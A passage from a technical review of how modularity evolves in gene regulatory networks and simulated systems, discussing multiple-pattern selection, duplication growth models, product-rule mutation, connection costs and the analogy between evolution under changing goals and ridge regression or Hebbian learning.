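Each gene's own group must therefore influence it more strongly than the other group does. The rule permits some links between the groups, but they usually reduce this difference, so a disturbance at the start is more likely to push the gene into the wrong state.

The same rule explains one of the controls, in which all ten genes had opposite states in the two patterns. Modularity did not increase, although every population evolved networks that could produce both patterns. Here $S$ is zero for every gene, and a network that can hold pattern I can already hold its mirror image, so the second pattern requires no further change to the network.

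The linear model gives the same results if we treat each pattern as an input that the matrix must return unchanged. Write pattern I as $(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b})$ and pattern II as $(\mathbf{a}, -\mathbf{b})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ each list the states of five genes. For small $\varepsilon$, the optimum for pattern I alone has ±0.1 in all 100 positions. For both patterns together it is

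$$A^* = \frac15\begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^T & 0 \\ 0 & \mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^T \end{pmatrix}$$

with ±0.2 inside the two groups and zeros between them. If pattern II is the mirror image of pattern I, the optimum goes back to ±0.1 everywhere. So requiring several patterns at once can produce modules in both linear and nonlinear networks, without goals that change over time.

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner note that bacteria in changing environments must also produce several activity patterns from one genotype. This requirement could therefore also explain why their metabolic networks are more modular, a finding that Kashtan and colleagues cite in support of varying goals.

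In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks*, Espinosa-Soto (2018) repeated the experiment with 500 larger populations, of which 475 adapted to both patterns. Modularity, now measured as the number of standard deviations above that of random networks with the same degrees, rose from −0.14 to 2.57. Even in networks with about 70 of the 100 possible links, it rose from 0.07 to 1.29. The networks had about as many links as mutation alone would produce, so the modules did not come from a loss of links.

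Espinosa-Soto also points out that these modules last, whereas modules evolved under varying goals decay when the switching stops. But the two cases aren't comparable, because stopping the switching removes one of the goals, while the gene networks still had to produce both patterns. The equivalent test for the gene networks would be to stop selecting for pattern II.

### How robust the gene-network result is

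Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, re-examined this model and found that the outcome depended on the selection method. They first copied the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation and chose parents by small tournaments, and modularity fell after they added pattern II. When they stopped copying the best networks and instead chose parents in proportion to fitness, modularity rose.

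They then compared several versions of the simulation, with 40 runs each. For two modules, the highest possible $Q$ is 0.5.

| Version | Best fitness | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 0.9488 | 0.339 |
| No crossover | 0.9476 | 0.196 |
| Ten best networks copied unchanged | 0.9472 | 0.274 |
| Tournaments of ten | 0.9371 | 0.278 |
| Same disturbances throughout the run | 0.9379 | 0.295 |

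In the reference version, networks exchange parts by crossover along the boundary between the expected modules. The 2010 simulations had no crossover, and without it $Q$ was only 0.196. Much of the modularity in the reference version therefore seems to depend on a boundary the experimenters supplied.

Qin and colleagues were surprised that modular networks did not take over. From each run they took the fittest of the most modular networks and the least modular of the fittest ones. The first group had an average $Q$ of 0.50 and a fitness of 0.9482, and the second had 0.17 and 0.9502. The second group's higher fitness means little, since they chose it from the fittest networks, but the small size of the gap suggests that selection did not strongly favor either kind. With 15 genes and seven patterns, the fitness gap was larger, 0.910 against 0.942.

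They also deleted every link between modules in the 40 less modular networks from the simpler task. Fitness increased in 24 of them, in one example from 0.9472 to 0.9502 after 20% of the links were removed. They found it paradoxical that evolution had missed these improvements. However, if the deletions had no real effect and the changes came only from random error in the fitness scores, 24 or more increases would still occur about 13% of the time. The count is therefore better evidence that many of the links were unnecessary than that they were harmful.

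The last row of the table shows the effect of fixing the random disturbances used to test networks. Normally the simulation draws new disturbances every generation, so fitness fluctuates slightly even though the required patterns stay the same. $Q$ was lower with fixed disturbances, and the gap was wider in a further comparison, where $Q$ was 0.185 with fixed disturbances and 0.337 with new ones. The fittest networks in the fixed version had equally fit neighbours, so Qin and colleagues suggested that those populations were stuck on plateaus and that small fluctuations help populations leave them. Change over time may therefore help modules evolve by making the search easier, even when the required patterns are constant.

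### A landscape without traps

Because its landscape has only one peak, the linear model cannot test whether changing goals help populations escape from local optima.

Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect local optima to increase the advantage of varying goals. That may be true for goals that share subgoals. But in the circuit simulations, which do have local optima, switching repeatedly between a goal and the same random goal made evolution slower than keeping the goal fixed, so varying the goal doesn't always help on a rugged landscape.

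A bigger problem for the comparison is that the model's speedup of 101 mostly reflects time spent reducing the penalty on a matrix that already works, and the circuit simulations did not count that time. To apply the simulations' standard to the two-dimensional identity example, we can start from a matrix of zeros and measure the time until the outputs are within 5% of their desired values. This takes 0.77 units of time under a fixed goal and 1.59 under rapid switching, so by this standard switching makes evolution about half as fast.

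The comparison is somewhat unfair to a matrix that evolves under switching, because that matrix achieves both goals. Still, the linear model does not explain why circuits reached their first perfect solution up to 95 times faster. The explanation has to include something the model leaves out, and local optima are the obvious candidate.

### The shape of the cost

Under a fixed goal, the mixed matrix wins because the cost is the sum of squares. If an output needs a total effect of 1 from $n$ equal inputs, one link of strength 1 costs 1, while $n$ links of strength $1/n$ cost

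$$n\left(\frac1n\right)^2 = \frac1n$$

With ten inputs, spreading the effect reduces the cost by 90%. The quadratic cost thus rewards having many weak links, which works against modules.

Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions when the cost is the sum of absolute values. In the two-dimensional example this isn't quite right, because the modular row (1, 0) and the mixed row (½, ½) then both cost 1. A modular matrix would have no reason to drift away. Their three-dimensional example supports them better. The cheapest matrix that achieves its first goal is

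$$A^* \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.34 & -0.47 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its absolute values add up to 4.81, compared with 5 for the modular matrix. The first output no longer uses the first input, so its separate module has disappeared. But the other two rows are unchanged, whereas under the quadratic cost all nine elements were nonzero. This cost favours having few links, which only sometimes reduces modularity.

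They report the same for costs that level off as elements grow, but this depends on the exact formula. If an element of size $a$ costs $a^2/(1+a^2)$, the modular row costs 0.5 and the mixed row 0.4, so mixing still has the lower cost. If it costs $|a|/(1+|a|)$, the modular row still costs 0.5 but the mixed row costs 0.67. A modular matrix could then survive under a fixed goal, although a matrix in which both outputs use the same input would have the same cost.

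So the prediction that modules decay under a fixed goal depends on the cost function, while the result for varying goals is less sensitive to it. If the goals together allow only one solution, evolution under rapid switching must end up near that solution for any of these cost functions, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

### Subgoals that never change

John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Evolution of Modularity*, based on a chapter of a textbook by Uri Alon, interprets the theory as predicting that highly variable subgoals lead to modules, while static ones lead to a "non-modular mess". The linear model with quadratic cost does generally produce non-modular structure when the goal never changes. But the essay's wording suggests that each subgoal must vary to get its own module, which doesn't follow from the model or from the circuit simulations. In the circuits, the two XOR subgoals became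 modules even though they never changed and only the way they were combined did.

The identity example already contains a static subgoal, since the first input and first output are 1 under both goals. The second input switches between 1 and −1, so the pooled inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). These have rank 2, so only one matrix achieves both goals, and it keeps the static subgoal separate.

The variation doesn't have to be this large. If the second input alternates between 1 and 2 and the outputs still equal the inputs, the rank remains 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first row settles at about (0.91, 0.05) under rapid switching, close to (1, 0).

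With more than one static subgoal, the prediction is partly right. Suppose there are three inputs, and each output should equal its own input. The first two inputs are always 1, and the third alternates between 1 and −1. The pooled inputs are

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which have rank 2, one less than the number of dimensions. Half the sum of the two columns is (1, 1, 0), and half their difference is (0, 0, 1). The goals therefore test the static pair and the varying input separately, but they never test the two static inputs against each other. For small $\varepsilon$, the optimum is

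$$A^* = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two static subgoals have merged into one block, separate from the varying subgoal. If the third input also stayed at 1, every element would be 1/3.

Some links between the blocks can last a long time. If the third row starts as (0.3, −0.3, 1), its first two elements cancel because the first two inputs are always equal. They cause no errors, so only the cost term removes them, at the slow rate $2\varepsilon$.

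The essay's example of a static system is the ribosome, which makes proteins in every cell. Its requirements hardly vary, and according to the essay most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. This observation is qualitative, and the essay describes its evidence in general that way. The ribosome resembles the static block in the calculation because its parts are hard to separate from one another, even though the ribosome as a whole is a distinct part of the cell.

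## 2013: Modularity without changing goals

The gene networks that had to hold two activity patterns became modular even though their task never changed. Modules can even appear in a network that has no task. Modules in a living cell are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that its ancestors faced changing goals. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether modularity is a target of selection or a by-product.

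### Growth by copying

Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident. The new protein at first binds the same partners as the old one, but later mutations remove some of these bonds. Solé and Valverde (2007), in *Spontaneous emergence of modularity in cellular networks*, turned this process into a growth model. Each step copies a randomly chosen node and its links, then removes some of the copy's links. The networks become modular as they grow, even though no step depends on how well they perform any function.

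Under these rules, a new link can only be a copy of an old one. If protein X binds Y, copies of X tend to bind Y and the copies of Y, so links accumulate between the two families. Two families whose founders were not linked never become linked. After many steps, the network has densely linked patches with few links between them.

How dense it gets depends on the rate of loss. Let the network have $N$ nodes and $L$ links, and let each of the copy's links disappear with probability $q$. The average node has $2L/N$ links, so on average

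$$\frac{dL}{dN} = 2(1-q)\frac{L}{N} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \propto N^{2(1-q)}, \qquad \frac{2L}{N} \propto N^{1-2q}$$

The average number of links per node keeps rising when $q < 1/2$ and falls when $q > 1/2$. *Local network growth* (2026), a review of such models, gives the same threshold.

Wang and Zhang (2007), in *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks*, ran a version of this model and compared it with yeast protein data. They began with two linked nodes and made 300 copies. The largest connected part of one resulting network had 212 nodes and a raw modularity $Q$ of 0.67, which was 29 standard deviations above the average for randomly rewired networks with the same degrees. Nine more runs gave similar values. The yeast network, using only interactions that experiments had detected directly, was 27 standard deviations above its own randomly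 rewired average.

Wang and Zhang say they removed links until parent and copy shared 90% of them. With so little loss, the expected number of links is about 6,200, or 41 per node, which is hard to reconcile with 90 of the 302 nodes having become detached. The 90% may be a slip. They report that many other settings also produced modules, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on that figure.

In Wang and Zhang's yeast data, whether two proteins shared a module explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether they shared a function. Yeast and fruit fly modules were no more alike than expected by chance, although many individual interactions were the same in both species. Wang and Zhang suggest that these modules are an evolutionary by-product. They estimate that their data covered only 25–50% of all yeast interactions, so better data might reveal modules that match functions more closely.

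Duplication alone also gets other features of protein networks wrong. *Simulated Evolution of Protein-Protein Interaction Networks with Realistic Topology* reports that models with only duplication typically leave about 20% of proteins in the largest connected part, compared with 73–89% in real networks. Adding new links fixes this, and duplication remains the main source of the modules. Emmert-Streib (2012), in *Limitations of Gene Duplication Models*, argues that gene duplication models lack crucial module-level features of real networks.

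Wang and Zhang's version can't produce triangles, although real protein networks have more of them than chance predicts. If we colour the two founding nodes red and blue and give every copy its parent's colour, links only join red nodes to blue ones, whereas a triangle would need a link between two nodes of the same colour. One remedy is to include proteins that bind to themselves, because a copy of such a protein also binds its parent.

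Duplication is therefore a good explanation for modules that don't match functions, but a poor one for circuits whose modules each compute a subgoal, because the growth rules don't involve a goal.

### A modular goal with a tangled interior

Friedlander and colleagues removed the conditions that had produced modules in earlier models. In their simulations, the goal never changes and connections carry no fitness penalty. The simulations differ only in how mutations alter the strength of a connection.

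An organism in their model has two layers. Matrix $B$ turns external signals into the activities of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, and matrix $A$ turns those activities into gene expression. The whole system therefore multiplies the signals by $AB$, and selection compares this product with a target matrix $G$:

$$F = -\lVert AB - G \rVert^2$$

In the single-matrix model of 2009, a goal that tested every input left only one solution. Here $G$ fixes the output for every possible signal and still leaves the interior open. Suppose $G$ is the identity matrix, so that each signal should affect only its own gene. Two identity matrices achieve this, but so do

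$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this second pair, both signals affect both transcription factors, and both factors affect both genes. The unwanted effects cancel exactly, so the two organisms are indistinguishable from the outside.

Any invertible $A$ gives a solution to $AB = I$, with $B = A^{-1}$. For $n \times n$ matrices, these solutions can vary in $n^2$ independent directions, but the diagonal ones can vary in only $n$ (16 and 4 when $n = 4$), so a solution picked at random has no chance of being modular. All the solutions are equally fit, so this model isolates the first of the two reasons for tangled designs, which is that they are more numerous.

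The exact cancellation needs connections of both signs. If all elements of $A$ and $B$ must be zero or positive, unwanted effects can only add up, so every solution for the identity goal is diagonal, apart from the order of the transcription factors. Consistent with this, Friedlander and colleagues note that adding random numbers can also produce sparse matrices when negative values are not allowed. They treat this as a special case because real regulators both activate and repress genes.

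### Adding and multiplying

Most simulations of evolution use sum-rule mutation, which adds a random number to an interaction strength. Product-rule mutation multiplies the strength by a random number instead:

$$\text{sum rule: } a \to a + z,\; z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma) \qquad\qquad \text{product rule: } a \to a\,z,\; z \sim \mathcal{N}(1,\sigma)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

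Friedlander and colleagues argue that the product rule is closer to biology. Mutations in a binding site change the binding energy by amounts that roughly add up, and binding strength depends exponentially on energy. Two mutations that each halve the strength would together reduce it to a quarter.

The simplest case has two strengths, $a$ and $b$, and the goal $a + b = 1$. Every point on this line is equally fit, including the even split (½, ½) and the sparse solutions (0, 1) and (1, 0). In simulations, populations reached the line under both rules, but they spread out along it under addition and gathered near one of the two sparse solutions under multiplication.

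With $\sigma = 0.1$, an additive mutation typically changes any link by 0.1. A multiplicative mutation changes a link of strength 0.5 by about 0.05, but a link of strength 0.01 by only 0.001. A population that drifts close to (0, 1) therefore slows down and stays there.

Friedlander and colleagues also solved the case with Fokker–Planck equations, which describe how a cloud of randomly moving particles spreads. They assumed a very large population and frequent, tiny mutations. Under addition, selection fixes the sum and does nothing to the difference $v = a - b$, which follows

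$$P(v,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8\pi Dt}}\; e^{-v^2/8Dt}$$

where $D$ measures how fast mutation spreads the population. The variance, $4Dt$, grows forever, and no point on the line is special.

Under multiplication, it is the logarithm of a strength that takes random steps of constant size. Near (0, 1), selection holds $b$ close to 1 and hardly affects $a$. If $c$ is the speed at which mutation pushes $\log a$ downwards, then

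$$P(\log a,\,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi Dt}}\; e^{-(\log a + ct)^2/4Dt}$$

and the median of $a$ shrinks as $e^{-ct}$. The push exists even when the multiplier averages exactly 1, because multiplying by 0.5 and then by 1.5 gives 0.75. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and no selection, 1,000 mutations reduce the median strength to about 0.6% of its starting value.

This downward push helps but isn't necessary. Friedlander and colleagues also tried a symmetric rule, with doubling as likely as halving, and still got sparse solutions. The goal limits how large a strength can usefully become, but nothing limits how small it can get.

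In the previous section, rotating the goals of the linear model turned a modular solution into a mixed one without affecting fitness or speed. Adding random noise of equal size to every element preserves this symmetry under rotation, because the noise has the same distribution after a rotation. Multiplicative mutation breaks the symmetry because it treats links that are zero differently from other links.

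### What the simulations found

In the full simulations, a population of 500 matrix pairs evolved towards a fixed goal. Each generation, the program duplicated the population, mutated about a tenth of the copies and selected 500 survivors from the 1,000, usually by small tournaments. When the goal was twice the 4×4 identity matrix, both mutation rules led to high fitness, but only the product rule led to diagonal matrices. For goals made of separate blocks, the product rule gave $A$ and $B$ the same block structure as the goal.

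The measure of modularity in these runs needs some care. It is

$$M = 1 - \frac{\text{mean size of the off-diagonal elements}}{\text{mean size of the diagonal elements}}$$

where the $n$ largest elements of each matrix count as its diagonal. This choice raises the score of any uneven matrix. A 4×4 matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers already has an $M$ of about 0.7, so only values near 1 are informative.

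Counting zeros gives more robust evidence. For a typical invertible $G$ without zeros, $A$ and $B$ can together have at most $n^2 - n$ zeros, and evolution under product-rule mutation reached this maximum (counting any element below 0.1% of the average in $G$ as zero). If $G$ has $k$ zeros, the evolved pairs have $n^2 - n + k$. For a diagonal goal, this makes both matrices diagonal. Sparseness therefore produces modularity when the goal is modular. When the goal has no zeros, the evolved matrices are still as sparse as possible for that goal, but they are often triangular, which is not modular.

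Friedlander and colleagues state the limit of $n^2 - n$ as a theorem for every invertible goal without zeros. That is too strong, as this product shows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&-1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two factors have 16 zeros in total, more than the supposed maximum of 12. Each layer splits into two modules even though every signal affects every gene. Such goals are exceptional, so they don't affect the simulations, but a sparse interior can evidently be modular without a modular goal.

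Larger systems took moderately longer to evolve. The time to reach a modular structure grew roughly as $n^{1.2}$ and the time to reach high fitness as $n^{1.4}$. From 3 to 15 dimensions, these times increase sevenfold and ninefold, while the number of elements increases 25-fold. The times grew more slowly than the number of elements partly because the mutation rate per element stayed the same, so larger matrices received more mutations in every generation.

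Populations often stayed on a plateau with a wrong arrangement of strong links, then improved suddenly. To leave the plateau, a new link had to grow while an old one shrank, and modularity dropped while both were present.

This helps explain why the result fails when selection is too strict. Populations then can't explore enough to bring the unneeded elements close to zero, so they remain stuck in non-modular solutions. If selection is too weak, the matrices become sparse but perform badly. If every individual carries about one new mutation per generation, further mutations damage good variants before they can spread, and fitness stays below the optimum.

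### Does selection favour these modules?

Friedlander and colleagues attribute the modularity to mutation, since sparse and mixed solutions are equally fit. Selection could still favor modular solutions if their mutated offspring were fitter than those of mixed solutions. We can test this with the two pairs of 2×2 matrices above. Multiplying any one of the eight elements of the tangled pair by 1.1 lowers fitness by 0.005. In the identity pair, the same mutation lowers fitness by 0.01 for four elements and has no effect on the other four, which are zero, so the average loss is also 0.005.

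So average robustness is the same, but the harm is distributed differently, since half of the identity pair's mutants are unharmed. Selection methods that compare ranks rather than amounts, such as tournaments, might favor this. Modularity in these simulations looks mostly like a by-product of mutation, perhaps with some help from selection.

Another limitation of the product rule is that a link of exactly zero can never become nonzero again, and a very weak one strengthens slowly. In real genomes, a single mutation can sometimes create or destroy a binding site. The simulations avoid the problem by starting with every possible link present, usually at low strength. Friedlander and colleagues could not think of a biological experiment that would compare the two rules.

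### Costly connections

Clune and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year by adding a connection cost. Their networks received patterns from an eight-pixel "retina" and were selected to detect whether both the left and the right half contained an object. After 25,000 generations with this goal fixed, $Q$ was 0.42 when selection favoured both performance and low connection costs, and 0.18 when it favoured performance alone. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. The median network also performed better with the cost, scoring 100% compared with 98% without it. When the goal changed to detecting an object on either side, networks that had evolved with the cost took a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. The cost depended on the length or number of links, not on the squares of their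 strengths as in the linear model, so spreading an effect over many weak links did not reduce it.

Some of the gap in raw $Q$ may reflect the smaller number of links, since sparse networks tend to score higher. The separation of left and right inputs is harder to explain this way.

Clune and colleagues also tested whether biased mutation could replace the connection cost. When links were ten times as likely to be removed as added, the number of links did not fall and no modules formed. The mutations differed from those of Friedlander and colleagues, which would explain the apparent contradiction between the results. In the retina networks, a lost link could return at full strength in one step, so nothing kept weak links weak. In the product rule, the slow change of small strengths apparently matters more than mutation's tendency to reduce them.

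### Combining the mechanisms

The results on changing goals still hold. In the circuit simulations, the control runs with a fixed goal did not become modular, so changing goals did cause modularity there. The by-product models weaken a different claim, that modules found in nature are evidence of a history of changing goals.

Friedlander and colleagues also see their mechanism, product-rule mutation, as a complement to modularly varying goals. They expect it to widen the range of conditions under which such goals produce modules. They cite as support Clune and colleagues, who found that connection costs and changing goals together gave higher modularity than either alone, and that connection costs kept modularity high when goals changed too slowly to have much effect by themselves.

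The linear model gives a reason to expect this. In its two-dimensional example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a fixed goal pulls the first row from (1, 0) towards (½, ½). If all elements change equally easily, the second element reaches 0.1 after about 11 units of time. Under product-rule mutation, the variation on which selection can act shrinks with the square of an element's size. While $a$, the second element, is small, it then grows as

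$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx 2\varepsilon a^2$$

if we ignore random drift. Starting from 0.001, it needs about 50,000 units to reach 0.1. Modules could then survive far longer epochs than under the original equation.

The same slowness would hurt a lineage whenever a new goal needs a link that has faded. The XOR circuits have to rewire their final part every time the goal changes, so multiplication might make them slower to adapt. Multiplication should help most when successive goals use the same links at different strengths.

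## 2014–2026: Evolution under changing goals as a form of learning

Parter, Kashtan and Alon wrote in *Facilitated Variation* (2008) that logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules evolved under goals that recombined the same subgoals "not only remember their history but also generalize to future environments". Kashtan and colleagues made a more modest claim in 2009, that a matrix under alternating goals "remembers" the previous goal. "Remember" and "generalize" have exact meanings in the linear model, because its fitness function is one that statisticians use to fit data.

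### Fitness as a regression

Suppose a statistician wants to predict a quantity from $N$ measurements by giving each measurement a coefficient and adding up the results. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which keeps them from growing large when there are few data. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix $A$, the 2009 fitness function (with the constant set to 0) is

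$$-F(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}(\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_t - u_{it})^2 + \varepsilon\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert^2\Big]$$

Each bracket is the quantity that ridge regression minimises, so selection fits a separate regression for each of the $N$ outputs, and $A^*$ is the standard ridge solution. The other parts of the model also have counterparts in regression.

| Regression | Linear model |
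|---|---|
| One observation | An input and its desired output |
| Coefficients | The elements of one row |
| Penalty | The cost parameter $\varepsilon$ |
| A batch of observations | A goal |
| Time spent fitting one batch | The epoch length $E$ |
| Prediction for a new observation | Performance under a new goal |

Switching goals corresponds to fitting the data in batches, with a few steps on each batch in turn. If two batches alternate quickly, the steps average out to a regression on the pooled data with penalty $2\varepsilon$.

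The fixed-goal example is then a regression with one observation and two unknown coefficients per row. Ridge regression favors the smallest coefficients that fit, which gives the matrix of halves. This matrix fits its one observation almost perfectly but predicts badly. If a new goal requires the output (3, 1) for the input (3, 1), the matrix of halves produces about (2, 2). A matrix that evolved under both goals produces (2.97, 0.99), although neither goal included this input. In this model, a matrix seems ready for a new goal because its past goals provided enough data to predict the correct output.

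The model evolves slowly when the goals are similar, a problem statisticians also face and call collinearity. When two measurements nearly always rise and fall together, it is hard to tell their effects apart.

Remembering an earlier goal means still fitting an earlier batch. If the goals have a common solution, fitting one batch does not worsen the fit to the others, and only the penalty causes slow forgetting.

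But the regression interpretation doesn't explain modularity, because the ridge penalty doesn't favour zero entries. A matrix that has evolved to $B$, the non-modular common solution from the 2009 examples, also immediately gives the correct output, (4, 2), for the input (3, 1). It matches the identity matrix in memory and generalisation without being modular.

The regression reading also doesn't require selection for future performance. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that finding structures that are fit over past environments seems to be conventional evolution rather than the evolution of evolvability. This is what happens in the linear model, and those structures also succeed under new goals when the new goals resemble the old ones in the right way.

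Memory can also differ between organisms that are equally fit. Suppose the current goal requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1). The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) both achieve it at the same cost. If the next input is (1, −1), the first row outputs 1 and the second outputs −1, so one lineage may already give the right output while the other has to reverse its own. Which row a lineage has can depend on which goals it evolved under earlier.

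*A model for the interplay between plastic tradeoffs and evolution in changing environments* (Tikhonov, Kachru and Fisher, 2020) studies this kind of effect. In its model, genomes of equal fitness can later evolve differently because of their past environments. The paper is about the strength of trade-offs between traits, and the effect doesn't depend on modules. The two rows above show why modules aren't needed, since each row has a single nonzero element and neither is more modular than the other.

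### Traits that selection favours together

Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, described evolution as learning in a nonlinear network, where traits influence one another as the organism develops. An organism begins with embryonic trait values $g_i$, which are heritable. Interactions $b_{ij}$, also heritable, then change the traits step by step. In the version that Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) used in *How evolution learns to generalise*, the rule is

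$$p_i(t+1) = p_i(t) + \tanh\Big(\tfrac12\sum_j b_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big) - 0.2\,p_i(t)$$

The middle term is the influence of the other traits, which the tanh function keeps between −1 and 1, and the last term is decay. After ten steps, selection compares the adult traits $\mathbf{p}$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, with a target $\mathbf{s}$ whose elements are all +1 or −1. The benefit is

$$w = \frac12\Big(1 + \frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{N}\Big)$$

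A slightly larger $b_{ij}$ pushes trait $i$ in the direction of trait $j$. This improves the match if $s_i$ and $p_j$ have the same sign and worsens it if they don't. The embryonic values evolve much faster than the interactions, so most of the time trait $j$ already has the sign that the target requires. Selection therefore changes the interactions roughly according to

$$\Delta b_{ij} \;\propto\; s_i\,p_j \;\approx\; s_i\,s_j$$

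Selection for two traits with the same sign strengthens a positive interaction between them, and selection for opposite signs strengthens a negative one. Over many targets, each interaction comes to reflect the average of $s_i s_j$. Neuroscientists know this as Hebb's rule, under which a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when they are active together.

The linear model obeys the same rule at first. When the matrix $A$ starts at zero, its initial equation of motion is $dA/dt = 2UV^T$, so each element grows in proportion to the product of its input and desired output. Growth later stops as the errors shrink. In the gene network, growth slows because the tanh function levels off.

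The interactions then act as a memory. Suppose selection has always favoured four traits with the same sign, and an embryo begins with three positive traits and one negative. During development, the three positive traits push the fourth towards positive, so the adult has the complete pattern. Watson and colleagues found that evolved networks could store several past phenotypes and rebuild them from partial patterns.

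The main idea does not depend on these particular equations. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* reports simulations in which the ideal values of several traits changed over the generations. Mutations evolved correlated effects on two traits when the traits' ideal values moved together, but not when those values moved independently.

### Accidental links between modules

Hebb's rule strengthens any correlation among past targets, including accidental ones. Experiments by Kouvaris and colleagues show how much this matters for modularity. Their organisms had 16 traits in four modules of four. Each module had two useful states, one the mirror image of the other, so the modules could combine in 16 ways. The network treats a whole pattern and its mirror image alike, which leaves eight distinct patterns. The experiments used only three of these as targets, for 20,000 generations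 each, and went through the three 150 times.

With + for one state of a module and − for its mirror image, the targets were:

| Target | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − |
| 2 | + | − | + | + |
| 3 | − | − | + | − |

Two traits in the same module have the same relation in every target, so the average of $s_i s_j$ is either 1 or −1. Modules 1 and 2 match in two targets and differ in one, which gives an average of 1/3. All six pairs of modules have an average of either 1/3 or −1/3. These averages would be 0 over the full set of patterns, so the nonzero values come from having only three targets.

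In an earlier version of the paper, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) report that the interactions that evolved under changing goals alone reproduced the correlations among the past targets, including the weak ones between modules. Noise in the targets made the interactions smaller without changing their relative strengths, and a penalty on the squares of the interactions had a similar effect. A penalty on their absolute values removed the links between modules and kept those within them.

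A simplified calculation explains the difference between the two costs. Suppose selection pulls an interaction $b$ towards the average correlation $c$, with a penalty $(b-c)^2$ for missing it, and the cost has weight $\lambda$. The best values are then

$$\text{quadratic cost: } b = \frac{c}{1+\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{absolute-value cost: } |b| = \max\Big(|c| - \frac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\Big)$$

The quadratic cost shrinks every interaction by the same percentage. The absolute-value cost subtracts the same amount from each, so weak interactions reach zero while strong ones survive. With $\lambda = 1$, and with $Q$ calculated from the sizes of the links between different traits, the results are:

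| | Link within a module | Link between modules | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Quadratic cost | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Absolute-value cost | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

Changing goals therefore made the links within modules stronger than the links between them, but separating the modules also required a penalty of the right form. Kouvaris and colleagues found no rate of switching that separated them without one. When the target changed every two generations, development produced a single pattern that combined the most common state of each module and matched none of the targets. When each target lasted four million generations, development produced only the first target.

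They measured how varied the adults were when development started from random embryonic values. Under the absolute-value cost, the variety fell from 16 bits, one for each trait, to four bits, one for each module. The modules then varied independently, and the network produced all the combinations. In the other conditions the variety fell below four bits, and one of the eight patterns never appeared.

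The accidental links explain why that pattern was missing. The pattern, (−, +, +, +), combines the rarer states of modules 1, 2 and 4 with the constant state of module 3. Each target agrees with four of the six accidental correlations, and four of the remaining patterns agree with three. The missing pattern agrees with none, so every link between modules disfavors it.

The strength of the cost also matters. All the patterns appeared for $\lambda$ between about 0.15 and 0.35, but at 0.4 the cost outweighed the benefit of having any interactions, and the network learned nothing. (The paper gives the range for $\ln\lambda$, but the numbers only make sense for $\lambda$ itself.)

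No cost can remove an accidental link that is as strong as a real one. Kouvaris and colleagues tested this on all 65,536 sets of past targets that can be drawn from the 16 patterns, setting the interactions directly by Hebb's rule to save computing time. The absolute-value cost made no difference with one or two targets and little difference in some cases with three to eight. With more than eight, it always gave perfect results.

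We can derive this threshold from the fact that any two modules match in exactly eight of the 16 patterns. Up to eight targets can therefore all show the same accidental relation between them. A ninth must break that relation, which lowers the accidental correlation below 1 and lets the cost remove it. However, four well-chosen targets are enough to make every accidental correlation zero. Whether changing goals provide evidence that two modules are separate therefore depends on which combinations occur as well as how many.

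Noise is a different case. In regression, adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs has the same average effect as a quadratic cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(V+\text{noise})-U\rVert^2 = \lVert AV-U\rVert^2 + k\sigma^2\lVert A\rVert^2$$

Kouvaris and colleagues cite this equivalence, but they added noise to the targets. In the linear model, noise in the targets lowers the average fitness of every matrix equally. In their network, the benefit is proportional to the match with the target, so zero-mean target noise leaves the average benefit unchanged. The noise must act in another way, probably by sometimes causing the wrong mutant to be selected, which slows the growth of the interactions. This agrees with their finding that noise delayed the loss of untried patterns but didn't prevent it.

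Their simulations follow a single genotype, keeping each beneficial mutation and discarding the rest. There are no competing lineages, so selection cannot favour a lineage for having descendants that adapt faster. The modules instead arise from the mutations' immediate effects on fitness.

### Range and the separation of variables

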